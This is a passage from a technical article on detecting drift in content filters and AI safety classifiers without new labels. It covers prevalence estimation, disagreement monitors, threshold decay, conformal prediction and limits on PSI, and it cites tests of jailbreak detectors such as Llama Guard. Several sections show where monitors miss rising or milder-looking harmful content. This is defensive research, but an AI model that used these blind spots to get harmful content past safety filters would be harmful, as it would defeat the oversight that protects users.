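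Even without drift, the recall estimate depends on very small probabilities. The filter passes 98,110 items a day, with an average estimated probability of harm of about one in a thousand. If the true average were three in a thousand, the filter would be missing nearly 300 harmful items a day and recall would be about 75%. To tell which average is correct, an operator would have to label thousands of passed items, which label-free estimation is meant to avoid.

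### Prevalence from a fixed confusion matrix

A different assumption solves the problem in the second row. Under pure label shift, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, so an operator can measure both once on labelled data. The flag rate then depends on prevalence alone, and rearranging its formula gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

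The example filter normally flags 1.89% of items, so the formula gives the correct prevalence of (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1%. If the flag rate rises to 2.78%, the formula gives 2%. Since the filter misses 10% of harmful items, the operator can infer that about 200 harmful items a day now get past it.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed the version for any number of classes. It uses the whole confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each class to items of each true class. Multiplying the observed shares of predicted classes by the inverse of this matrix gives the new prevalence of each class. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes, recall and the false positive rate need only differ, since otherwise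 a flag would carry no information about harm. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a "soft" matrix, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of the final decisions.

For rare harms, the estimate needs a lot of data. In a window of 1,000 items, chance variation in the flag rate gives the example filter's estimate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, half the prevalence. The estimate can even be negative, because the flag rate sometimes falls below the false positive rate. With a full day of 100,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.05 points, and error in the false positive rate matters more than chance variation in the flag rate. A false positive rate measured on 10,000 harmless items has a standard error of 0.1 points, which contributes a standard error of about 0.11 points to the prevalence estimate however long the monitor runs.

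A change in the harmless traffic can make the formula greatly overestimate prevalence. The new harmless topic raises the flag rate to 3.8%, and the formula then gives a prevalence of more than 3%, although the true figure is still 1%. A fall in recall has the opposite effect, because the classifier flags a smaller share of the harmful inputs and the formula underestimates prevalence.

Expectation-maximisation is another way to estimate prevalence under label shift. It uses every item's calibrated probability instead of only whether the classifier flagged it:

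1. Start with the old prevalence.
2. Adjust each item's odds of being harmful to suit the current prevalence estimate.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until it settles.

When prevalence doubles in the example filter, the first average is about 1.7%, and further rounds raise it to 2%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that this method was clearly better than the confusion matrix in earlier comparisons, provided the probabilities were well calibrated.

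Their own method, LEIP, needs a weaker form of calibration. It accepts the classifier's most confident decisions as correct and uses the class shares among them as a first estimate. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident, adjusting each one's probabilities to the current shares, assigning the most likely class and updating the shares. Once all items are labelled, it relabels every item using the final shares. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, LEIP consistently beat expectation-maximisation.

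The method is less suited to a filter for rare harms than to those collections, where modern classifiers separate the classes well. LEIP counts labels, so an item with a 30% chance of being harmful counts as harmless. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and no drift, it would estimate the example filter's prevalence at about 0.75% instead of 1%.

All these estimators assume that the classifier's ability to tell harmful from harmless items has not changed. They can detect a rise in missed harmful items caused by more of them arriving, but not one caused by the classifier becoming worse at catching them.

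### Models that agree on old data and disagree on new data

Many different classifiers can fit the same training data equally well but label a new input differently. Disagreement methods look for such inputs. An input on which all the classifiers agree probably resembles the training data, but if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the deployed classifier.

In the simplest version, an operator trains the same model twice with different random settings and uses the share of new items on which the two copies disagree as the estimated error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by about 18 percentage points on product reviews and 17 on toxic comments. In both tests, the two copies started from the same pretrained language model, so they probably shared many mistakes.

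*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which trains additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the original training data but disagree with it as much as possible on a sample of new inputs. Detectron raises an alarm if they disagree more on the new sample than on an ordinary held-out sample. Each check requires that training data and another round of training.

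Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M to avoid both requirements:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over the class scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores.
2. Draw a sample of held-out old inputs. Use the distributions to generate many alternative sets of labels, measure how often each set differs from the classifier's normal decisions, and keep the highest rate.
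3. Repeat this on many samples to learn how high that maximum usually gets.
4. Do the same with a sample of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the maximum exceeds, say, 90% of the usual values.

The table shows how often four monitors detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with samples of 10 and 50 inputs and an intended false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Monitor | Heart-disease records | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides |
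|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9%, 27% | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% |
| Domain classifier | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |

The disagreement methods detected much more drift from ten inputs than the two-sample tests did. The most striking case is CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection built to resemble CIFAR-10. Accuracy had dropped on CIFAR-10.1, but the domain classifier could barely distinguish the two collections. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart disease data with 50 inputs.

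Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test whether D3M raises false alarms when data change harmlessly. They trained a model to predict deaths within 14 days on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance did fall, and D3M and the other monitors raised alarms.

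The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. If the correct labelling rule has not changed and the classifier has become less accurate, some rule that fits the old data must disagree with the classifier more on the new data, because the correct rule does. To prove the reverse, that more disagreement implies more errors, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a limit on the old error rate and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between old and new inputs. But disagreement is such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ. No real classifier can meet the condition, so the proof does not establish that an alarm means the classifier has become less accurate. For example, two rules may well disagree about new slang that the deployed classifier handles correctly.

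D3M also resembles a confidence monitor more than its description suggests. The alternative labels would otherwise mostly repeat the classifier's decisions, so Nguyen and colleagues sample them in proportion to adjusted class probabilities. The chance that a label differs is then roughly one minus the adjusted confidence. A threat that the classifier confidently labels safe therefore adds very little disagreement.

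Small samples are also less of an advantage for a filter than they seem. Every input in the shifted samples came from the new distribution, whereas most 50-item samples of the example filter's traffic would contain no harmful items.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

An operator with labels for past decisions can train a second model to predict whether the classifier is wrong about an item, then track those predictions on new traffic. Sandoval and Topcu describe two precursors to their method. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use a trained error estimator to monitor the proportion of items with a high error, and the Suitability Filter of Pouget and colleagues (2025) checks for a drop in accuracy over a whole data set.

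Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification (August 2026), uses the classifier's internal activations and trains separate error estimators for passed and blocked items. If the estimators are calibrated on current traffic, their average prediction for passed items equals the true share of misses among them. This is the same principle as average confidence, but with better-informed probabilities. Drift can break this calibration too, so the monitor counts items whose estimated chance of being correctly classified falls below 50% or 95%, rather than relying on the average. It raises an alarm when such items stay more frequent than in a drift-free sample.

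Sandoval and Topcu tested detection using Llama Guard 3 and a set of recorded prompt-answer pairs. They left ten categories of harm out of the estimators' training data, then added one category at a time to clean traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They repeated this ten times for each category.

| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Median share of added items at the alarm | False alarms in 90 clean runs |
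|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | not reported | not reported | 90 |

About 420 items from the added category had arrived by the time it reached 11.5% of traffic, and about 570 by the time it reached 13.4%. The error estimators therefore gave a somewhat earlier warning, but they also raised more false alarms. At the example filter's volume, 14 false alarms in 90 runs of this length would mean nearly one a day. The KS test may also have raised its alarms later partly because of how often it ran. Its median and lower quartile were both 13.4%, which suggests that it could raise an alarm only at fixed points in the stream. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer a learned error estimator to a plain KS test if the only aim is detection.

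Thresholded confidence failed because the share of low-confidence items differed slightly between two samples of clean traffic. It was 6.1% in the data used to set the alarm level and 7.3% in the test traffic. That difference would shift an accuracy estimate by only about one percentage point, but over thousands of items it was enough to trigger the alarm in every run.

All ten categories mainly caused misses, so Sandoval and Topcu also built two streams of harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocks. The monitor raised an alarm in every run with both streams, at a median share of 5.7%, and correctly traced the problem to the blocked items.

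The experiment simulated drift by introducing harm categories from a labelled data set on a fixed schedule, so nobody was adapting to the filter. The 90 clean runs were also variations on one stream, not independent samples of traffic. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, which a commercial service that returns only a score does not provide. Even the earliest category median was 6.3% of traffic, while all harmful items together make up 1% of what the example filter screens.

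### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine the new accuracy only if a further assumption fixes P(y|x), the probability that each new input is harmful. Knowing that probability for every input would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating the error rate without labels is, in general, as hard as solving the classification problem again for the new data.

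In the filter example, the same scores are consistent with very different error rates. The scores seen when prevalence doubles could come from a label shift, with 90% recall and 200 misses a day, or from a covariate shift, with 94% recall and about 100 misses. They could also come from a day with 4,000 harmful items, half of them disguised so well that they score like harmless ones. Recall would then be 45.5%, and the filter would miss 2,180 harmful items.

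An operator can estimate the error rate under each assumption that seems plausible and report the range. The table lists what each method requires and an example of a shift that breaks it.

| Method | What must stay the same | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, including the recall estimate | The chance of harm at each score | Prevalence doubles |
| Difference of confidences | The gap between confidence and accuracy | New inputs on which the classifier is more overconfident |
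| Average thresholded confidence | The match between the error rate and the share of items below the confidence threshold | New varieties of a known class |
| PAPE | The chance of harm for each input, with old data that cover the new inputs | A policy change, or a kind of input absent from the old data |
| Confusion matrix | Recall and the false positive rate | A harmless topic that the classifier often flags |
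| Expectation-maximisation and LEIP | What harmful and harmless inputs look like | Harmful users adopt a new code |
| Detectron and D3M | The correct label for each input | A policy change |
| Learned error estimators | The link between the classifier's internal state and its errors | Misses that look like correct decisions from the inside |

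## How a calibrated threshold goes out of date

An operator usually chooses a threshold on labelled data to meet a target, such as 90% recall, and then applies it to traffic that keeps changing. The threshold can stop meeting its target even if the classifier still separates harmful from harmless items almost as well as before. The operator therefore needs to check the ranking of inputs, the calibration of probabilities and the threshold separately.

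### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

ROC-AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't change if the items stay in the same order. Calibration also depends on how common harm is. A threshold is valid if it still meets the target the operator chose it for.

A badly calibrated classifier can have a valid threshold. The example filter's predicted probabilities are far too high at its threshold, yet it achieves 90% recall. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that predict antimicrobial resistance. An uncalibrated model can work at a fixed threshold if somebody has measured its error rates there on outside data, but that threshold can't depend on a predicted 0.3 meaning a 30% risk.

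Good ranking also does not guarantee a valid threshold. In *Reply*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) discuss a model that detects weak heart function from electrocardiograms. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.973 in the original population and 0.96 in Kenya, but the original cutoff of 9.7 did not transfer to the Kenyan population.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. The detector's ROC-AUC fell from 0.985 on the original data to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.366. At the old threshold, its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

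Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, but the F1 figures only partly support this. The best possible threshold, which they found using labels, gave an F1 of 0.678, so moving the threshold could recover about a third of the loss. The rest of the loss came from poorer ranking and a different prevalence, which also affects F1.

### What the labelled data fix

To set a threshold for 90% recall, an operator scores a sample of known harmful items and picks the score that 90% of them meet or exceed. With 200 such items, sampling error can put the true recall between about 86% and 94%. Thresholds for other targets are set with different data and fail for different reasons.

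| Target | Data that set the threshold | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall | Harmful items | The scores of harmful items |
| 1% false positive rate | Harmless items | The highest scores among harmless items |
| 1,890 blocked items a day | All traffic, without labels | The volume of traffic and the share of it above the threshold |
| Block whatever is more likely harmful than not | Both classes, in their true proportions | The chance of harm at each score |

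The example filter's threshold of 2.33 meets the first three targets, so its operator may never have decided which one matters. That choice becomes important when the traffic changes and the same threshold no longer meets all three.

The labelled data also reflect the policy in force when they were labelled and the method used to find harmful items. If the policy changes, the old recall figure describes the wrong set of items. If the labels come mostly from items that the filter caught, measured recall is too high. Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful items each day, and user reports reveal 20 of the 100 it misses. Measured recall is then 900/920, or 98%. If the operator raised the threshold until the filter caught 90% of the known items, it would catch 828, which is only 83% of the 1,000.

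### When prevalence rises from 1% to 5%

Suppose a pure label shift raises the share of harmful items from 1% to 5%. An item whose correct probability of harm was 0.50 before the shift had odds of 1 to 1. Harmless items used to outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and now outnumber them 19 to 1, so every item's odds of being harmful rise by a factor of 99/19 = 5.21. This item's odds are now 5.21 to 1, a probability of 5.21/6.21 = 0.84.

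All the old probabilities are therefore too low, but recall at the fixed threshold is still 90%. The filter now catches 4,500 of 5,000 harmful items and blocks 950 harmless ones, so precision rises from 48% to 83%.

Whether the threshold is out of date depends on its purpose. If the target was 90% recall, nothing needs to change. If the operator chose it to balance missed harm against false blocks, it is now too high. An item at the threshold used to have a 6% chance of being harmful, so the operator was accepting about 15 false blocks to catch one more harmful item. The chance is now 26%, or about three false blocks for each additional harmful item caught. Lowering the threshold to 1.87 would restore the old trade-off and raise recall to 96%.

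### When harmless scores rise

Suppose prevalence stays at 1% and the scores of harmless items all rise by 0.5, perhaps because ordinary users have started using slang that the classifier associates with abuse. The number of harmless items blocked each day rises from 990 to about 3,360, but ROC-AUC falls only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

Users complain, and the operator raises the threshold by 0.5. The table shows the result, along with a case in which scores for harmful inputs have also risen by 0.5.

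| Situation | Threshold | Harmless blocked | Harmful blocked | All blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.33 | 990 | 900 | 1,890 | 90% |
| Harmless scores rise | 2.33 | 3,360 | 900 | 4,260 | 90% |
| Harmless scores rise, operator raises the threshold | 2.83 | 990 | 783 | 1,773 | 78% |
| All scores rise | 2.33 | 3,360 | 963 | 4,320 | 96% |
| All scores rise, operator raises the threshold | 2.83 | 990 | 900 | 1,890 | 90% |

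If only harmless scores have risen, the operator's correction more than doubles the number of missed harmful items, from 100 to 217 a day. No dashboard shows this increase, since the flag rate and the number of complaints are back near their usual levels. A monitor of the score distribution reads the same before and after the correction, because moving the threshold does not change any scores.

If all scores have risen, the same correction is exactly right. The operator cannot tell from the flag rate which case applies, because 4,260 and 4,320 blocked items differ by only about one standard deviation of daily chance variation. The highest scores provide some evidence, since about 190 items a day score above 4.5 in the first case and 350 in the second, nearly all of them harmful. But a rise in prevalence would also increase the number of items above 4.5.

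A similar change in the scores of harmless inputs may explain the results of *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which tested fake-news classifiers on unfamiliar topics. When the share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12%, one classifier's precision dropped from 99% to 70%, while its recall fell only from 99% to 95%. The reported figures imply that most of the loss of precision came from genuine articles scoring higher than before, which raised the false positive rate from about 0.6% to 5.5%. The study attributes the loss to a threshold that no longer suited the prevalence, but with an unchanged false positive rate, the lower prevalence would have reduced precision only to about 96%.

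In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal state. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector's false positive rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

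Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives back near 5% but reduced detection. For a linear classifier on Llama-2's activations, the average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95% to 71%, and with Vicuna it fell from 77% to 40%. The attack prompts and their scores did not change. This comparison uses the difference between curated and real prompts as a substitute for change over time. A threshold set on real traffic from the start would have produced fewer false positives.

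When a group of attacks has similar scores, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many of them a detector catches. One detector caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a jump that an average recall figure would hide.

Some automatic corrections, like the operator's, move the threshold to the score that has the same percentile in the new data as the old threshold had in the old data. This keeps the flag rate constant, which is appropriate if all scores have moved together but not if prevalence has changed. *Lev-3B* (2026) tried a version of this with a language model that detects anomalies in computer logs, using logs from a system that was not in its training data. The old threshold gave an F1 of 28%, the percentile-matched threshold gave 18%, and a threshold of 0.5 gave 43%. With a second model, adapting the threshold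 roughly doubled F1, but to no more than 12%.

### Calibration decay in deployed models

Medicine offers the clearest evidence on how deployed models perform over time, because hospitals eventually learn what happened to their patients. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The calibration slope in the table compares predicted with observed log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

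| System | ROC-AUC at validation, in the first six months, later | Calibration slope at the same stages |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk prediction from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the change in ROC-AUC was still within the margin of error. The scan-based system lost more of its ranking ability. Changes in patients' demographics correlated only weakly with the decay. Calibration fell most when inputs were missing or arrived late, and hospitals can track both without labels. These are correlations within four systems, so they do not prove that missing data caused the decay.

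Population surveys show a similar gap. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* froze a model of severe tooth loss in 2016 and applied it to surveys up to 2024. ROC-AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so the model predicted about 27% more cases than were observed.

Calibration can fluctuate rather than decay steadily. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score frozen in 2015 to surveys up to 2023. ROC-AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, while the ratio of observed to predicted attempts was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023. Scaling the predictions down to fit 2017 would have given about a fifth too few attempts in 2021. Unlabelled data would not have revealed the fall in 2017, because that year's answers implied slightly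 more attempts than in 2015, but the surveys recorded fewer.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which all predicted risks are too high or too low by a similar amount, from structural drift, in which the predictors' weights have changed. Re-estimating the baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires a new model. In intensive-care data from 2010 to 2020, many risk factors changed in importance, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the fitted model showed only level drift. Estimating the new baseline still required knowing which patients had died.

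### Adjusting probabilities to a new prevalence

Under pure label shift, an operator can correct the probabilities without new labels. If π is the old prevalence, π′ the new one and p an item's old probability of harm, the new probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

With π = 0.01, π′ = 0.05 and p = 0.50, the formula gives 0.84, as in the first example. It keeps the items in the same order, so applying it with a fixed probability cutoff has the same effect as moving the threshold on the original scores.

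Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, combined this known formula with expectation-maximisation, which estimates π′ from unlabelled data. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested them on data in which one class made up 10%. Accuracy was 90.1% without adjustment, 93.6% with it and 94.0% when they supplied the true prevalence. On medical records of diabetes, accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. When prevalence had not changed, the adjustment lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

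Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test of whether prevalence has changed, to avoid needless adjustments. In their ten runs, the test was significant whenever prevalence differed from the training data and never when it did not.

The adjustment can make the probabilities less accurate if the change is not a pure label shift. When harmless scores rise by 0.5 in the example filter, expectation-maximisation attributes the extra high scores to harmful items and estimates prevalence at about 2.8% instead of 1%. The test would also give a significant result on a day's traffic. An item whose old probability was 0.50 would then get an adjusted probability of 0.74, although only about 20% of items with that score are now harmful.

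### Temperature scaling on old data

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's log-odds by a constant T, which the operator chooses so that the probabilities best fit a labelled sample. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that the method never changes the predicted class. It also doesn't change the ranking of two-class scores, so it cannot restore lost recall if the operator rescales the threshold in the same way.

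Temperature scaling also cannot correct a classifier that is wrong about the baseline. It maps a score of 0 to a 50% probability whatever the value of T, but in the example filter the chance of harm reaches 50% only at a score of 3.08. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found a related bias, in which average predictions after temperature scaling did not match the true class shares even on data like those used to fit T. An operator who plans to adjust for prevalence therefore needs a calibration map with an offset as well as a scale.

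Using T on new traffic assumes that the classifier is still as overconfident as it was when T was fitted. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested this by training image classifiers on some subtypes of each class and holding back others. On one data set, the calibration error after temperature scaling was 1.4 percentage points for familiar subtypes and 17.8 for new ones. Without scaling, the error for new subtypes was 21.7 points. For satellite images with heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no benefit from a temperature fitted on clear images (the error went from 0.400 to 0.403).

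Recalibration can also leave a classifier worse calibrated than if it had not been recalibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports this for image classifiers under severe shifts, and Luo and colleagues saw it after a very mild change, translating prompts out of English and back. The detector ranked the translated prompts as accurately as the originals, but a calibration map fitted on the old data raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171.

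New labels are more dependable. Luo and colleagues used a labelled portion of WildJailbreak to adjust only the threshold, which raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.664. Xin and colleagues updated a toxicity filter itself on selected labelled examples and raised its recall on an unfamiliar collection of hate speech from 71% to 85%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels and promises that the set will contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage. For a content filter, the method works as follows:

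1. For each old labelled item, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the cutoff q that 90% of these values do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
3. For a new item, include each label whose probability is at least 1 − q.
4. Act on the result if the set has exactly one label. Otherwise, send the item to a reviewer.

If q is 0.3, an item with a 0.9 probability of harm gets the set {harmful}, and an item at 0.5 gets an empty set. If q is 0.7, the item at 0.5 gets both labels.

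The conformal coverage guarantee holds if old and new items come from the same distribution. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 weighting each old item by w(x), the density of x in the new traffic divided by its density in the old. The threshold is then the weighted 90% point of the old items' scores. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) restates their guarantee, which holds when the weights are exactly right.

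In practice, an operator must estimate the weights, usually with a domain classifier. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new items, an item to which it assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, reweighting also requires that the relationship between inputs and labels stay the same and that the old data cover the new inputs. The same conditions limit PAPE.

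Even perfect weights can fail when the old sample contains too few inputs like the new ones. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs a case in which some new inputs fall in a tiny region where old inputs almost never fall. A typical old sample then contains nothing from that region, and coverage drops below the promised rate.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common diagnostic. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) uses it to show when a few old items carry most of the weight. If 10 of 300 items have a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 17, so the cutoff is based on very little evidence.

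Even a valid guarantee of 90% coverage does not ensure any level of recall. Harmful items are 1% of the example filter's traffic, so the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every harmful item while overall coverage stayed at 99%. Under covariate shift, an operator can address this by computing q from old harmful items alone, using the same weights, but that leaves far fewer items for the calculation.

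### Leong's test of the weights

Leong applied an approximate version of weighted conformal prediction to four safety classifiers after three kinds of shift: paraphrases, real jailbreaks and adversarial endings. The weights came from a logistic regression on the classifiers' embeddings and were limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old items from new ones perfectly, so all 300 old items got the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

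The effective sample size was then 300, the maximum, which an operator could easily mistake for a healthy result. After paraphrasing, coverage for Llama Guard 3 fell from 89% to about 18%, and the weights raised it only to 19%. Coverage for DeBERTa, the only classifier with informative weights, fell from 91% to 40% after paraphrasing, and the weights raised it to 79%.

Part of the problem is that the embeddings have more dimensions than there are items. Leong randomly split unshifted embeddings from Text-Moderation, one of the three affected classifiers, into "old" and "new" groups. The regression labelled 94% of its training items correctly but did no better than chance on items it hadn't been trained on. Even without any shift, 30% of the weights hit the minimum.

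Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA made the weights informative again. On the real jailbreaks, coverage rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights were uninformative with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights were uninformative with 128. Leong did not repeat the coverage measurement on the other two shifts.

These gains are hard to interpret because the labels changed along with the inputs, from all harmless in the old items to all harmful in the new ones. The cutoff q therefore reflected only how well each classifier recognises harmless prompts, and reweighting those prompts cannot show how well it recognises harmful ones. Coverage can still rise, because a higher q puts both labels in more of the sets, and a set with both labels always contains the right one. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so some of the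 recovered coverage may consist of items that the filter would have sent to a reviewer.

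## Changes in harmful content that the indicators miss

An operator resets a threshold or reweights old labels only after noticing that something has changed. But the number of harmful items that get past a filter can multiply while most indicators barely move, even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. This can happen when harmful items become more common, when the mix of harmful items changes, or when the platform or its users change what counts as harmful.

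### Rising prevalence and the ceiling on PSI

Under pure label shift, PSI cannot exceed a limit that depends only on the old prevalence π and the new prevalence π′:

PSI ≤ (π′ − π) ln[π′(1 − π) / (π(1 − π′))]

The limit applies to scores, single features and any combination of features, wherever the analyst draws the bins. The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose the monitor had the true label of every item as well as its content. When prevalence changes, all harmful items become more common by the same factor, π′/π, and the frequency of all harmless items changes by the factor (1 − π′)/(1 − π). The label therefore captures the whole change, and the content adds nothing.
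2. PSI over just two bins, harmful and harmless, is (π′ − π) ln(π′/π) + (π − π′) ln[(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]. This simplifies to the limit above.
3. A real monitor lacks the labels and sorts items into bins by content, which discards information. By the data-processing inequality, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts it, transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions. The inequality holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and PSI is the sum of two such divergences, so PSI cannot rise either.

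For the example filter, which starts at a prevalence of 1%, the limit gives these values:

| New prevalence | Harmful items missed per day | Highest possible PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 300 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.066 |
| 6.3% | 630 | 0.10 |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.25 |

An operator who waits for a PSI of 0.10 will therefore get no alarm from large samples until misses have risen more than sixfold. PSI reaches even these values only if the bins separate harmful from harmless items perfectly. When prevalence doubles, splitting the example filter's scores at the threshold gives a PSI of 0.0035, half the maximum for that change, and ten quantile bins give 0.0009. In small samples, chance differences hide the change. Two samples of 1,000 items from the same distribution have an average PSI of 0.018 over ten bins, more than twice the maximum that a doubling of prevalence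 can produce.

The limit can also help diagnose drift. If large samples give a PSI of 0.10 and prevalence cannot plausibly have risen from 1% to 6.3%, something else must have changed too. For example, a new kind of post might have filled a bin that used to be almost empty.

A test on the flag rate detects the doubling in a day's traffic, because the rise in blocked items is about 13 times the standard deviation expected from chance.

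*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) notes that label shift leaves a fixed classifier's recall unchanged. A recall monitor would therefore correctly raise no alarm, but an operator responsible for the total harm would want one.

### Harmful posts that look milder

Suppose prevalence stays at 1%, but insinuation replaces crude threats. The mean score of harmful posts falls from 3.61 to the threshold of 2.33, and their standard deviation stays at 1. Recall falls from 90% to 50%, so the filter misses 500 harmful posts a day instead of 100.

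The flag rate falls from 1.89% to 1.49%. The formula for calculating prevalence from the flag rate still uses a recall of 90%, so its estimate of prevalence falls to 0.55%. The table compares the actual changes with the formula's results.

| Per day | Before | Harmful posts look milder | Prevalence falls to 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 551 |
| Harmful posts blocked | 900 | 500 | 496 |
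| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 500 | 55 |
| All posts blocked | 1,890 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Posts scoring above 4.5 | 187 | 15 | 103 |

The drop in blocked posts is about seven times its chance variation, so a test on the flag rate would certainly raise an alarm. But an operator who takes the formula at face value will conclude that misses have nearly halved, when they have risen fivefold. The other indicators react weakly or not at all:

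- The KS distance is 0.0048, below the 5% critical value of 0.0061 for two samples of 100,000. The critical value falls to 0.0048 only with about 160,000 posts in each sample.
- PSI for the scores, over ten quantile bins, is about 0.00003, a tenth of its critical value.
- Mean confidence falls by 0.0008, about one and a half times its chance variation between two days.
- The recall estimate based on calibrated confidence falls to 82%, with an estimated 104 misses.

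If harmful posts make up 1% of traffic and only those posts change, the KS distance cannot exceed 0.01 for any score or feature the operator tracks. With ten quantile bins, the change can move at most one percentage point of traffic from one bin to another, which gives a PSI of 0.002. Rabanser and colleagues had similar trouble detecting the removal of photographs from a single image class.

In the last row of the table, only 15 posts score above 4.5, whereas about 103 would if harmful posts had simply become rarer. An operator who counts very high scores could therefore reject that explanation. But the same scores would also fit if all 1,000 harmful posts had disappeared and 1,000 harmless posts on a new topic had replaced them. The filter would then miss no harmful posts, and it would have blocked 500 of the new posts by mistake. The operator needs labels to determine whether the posts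 in this group are harmful.

### DriftGuard on real comments

Xin and colleagues observed a change in the mix of abuse in real data. They trained a toxicity classifier on older reader comments from the Civil Comments collection, set its threshold for a recall of at least 85%, and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. They also trained a classifier on another set of toxic comments, from Jigsaw, and tested it on DynaHate, a collection built to contain hate speech that is hard to classify.

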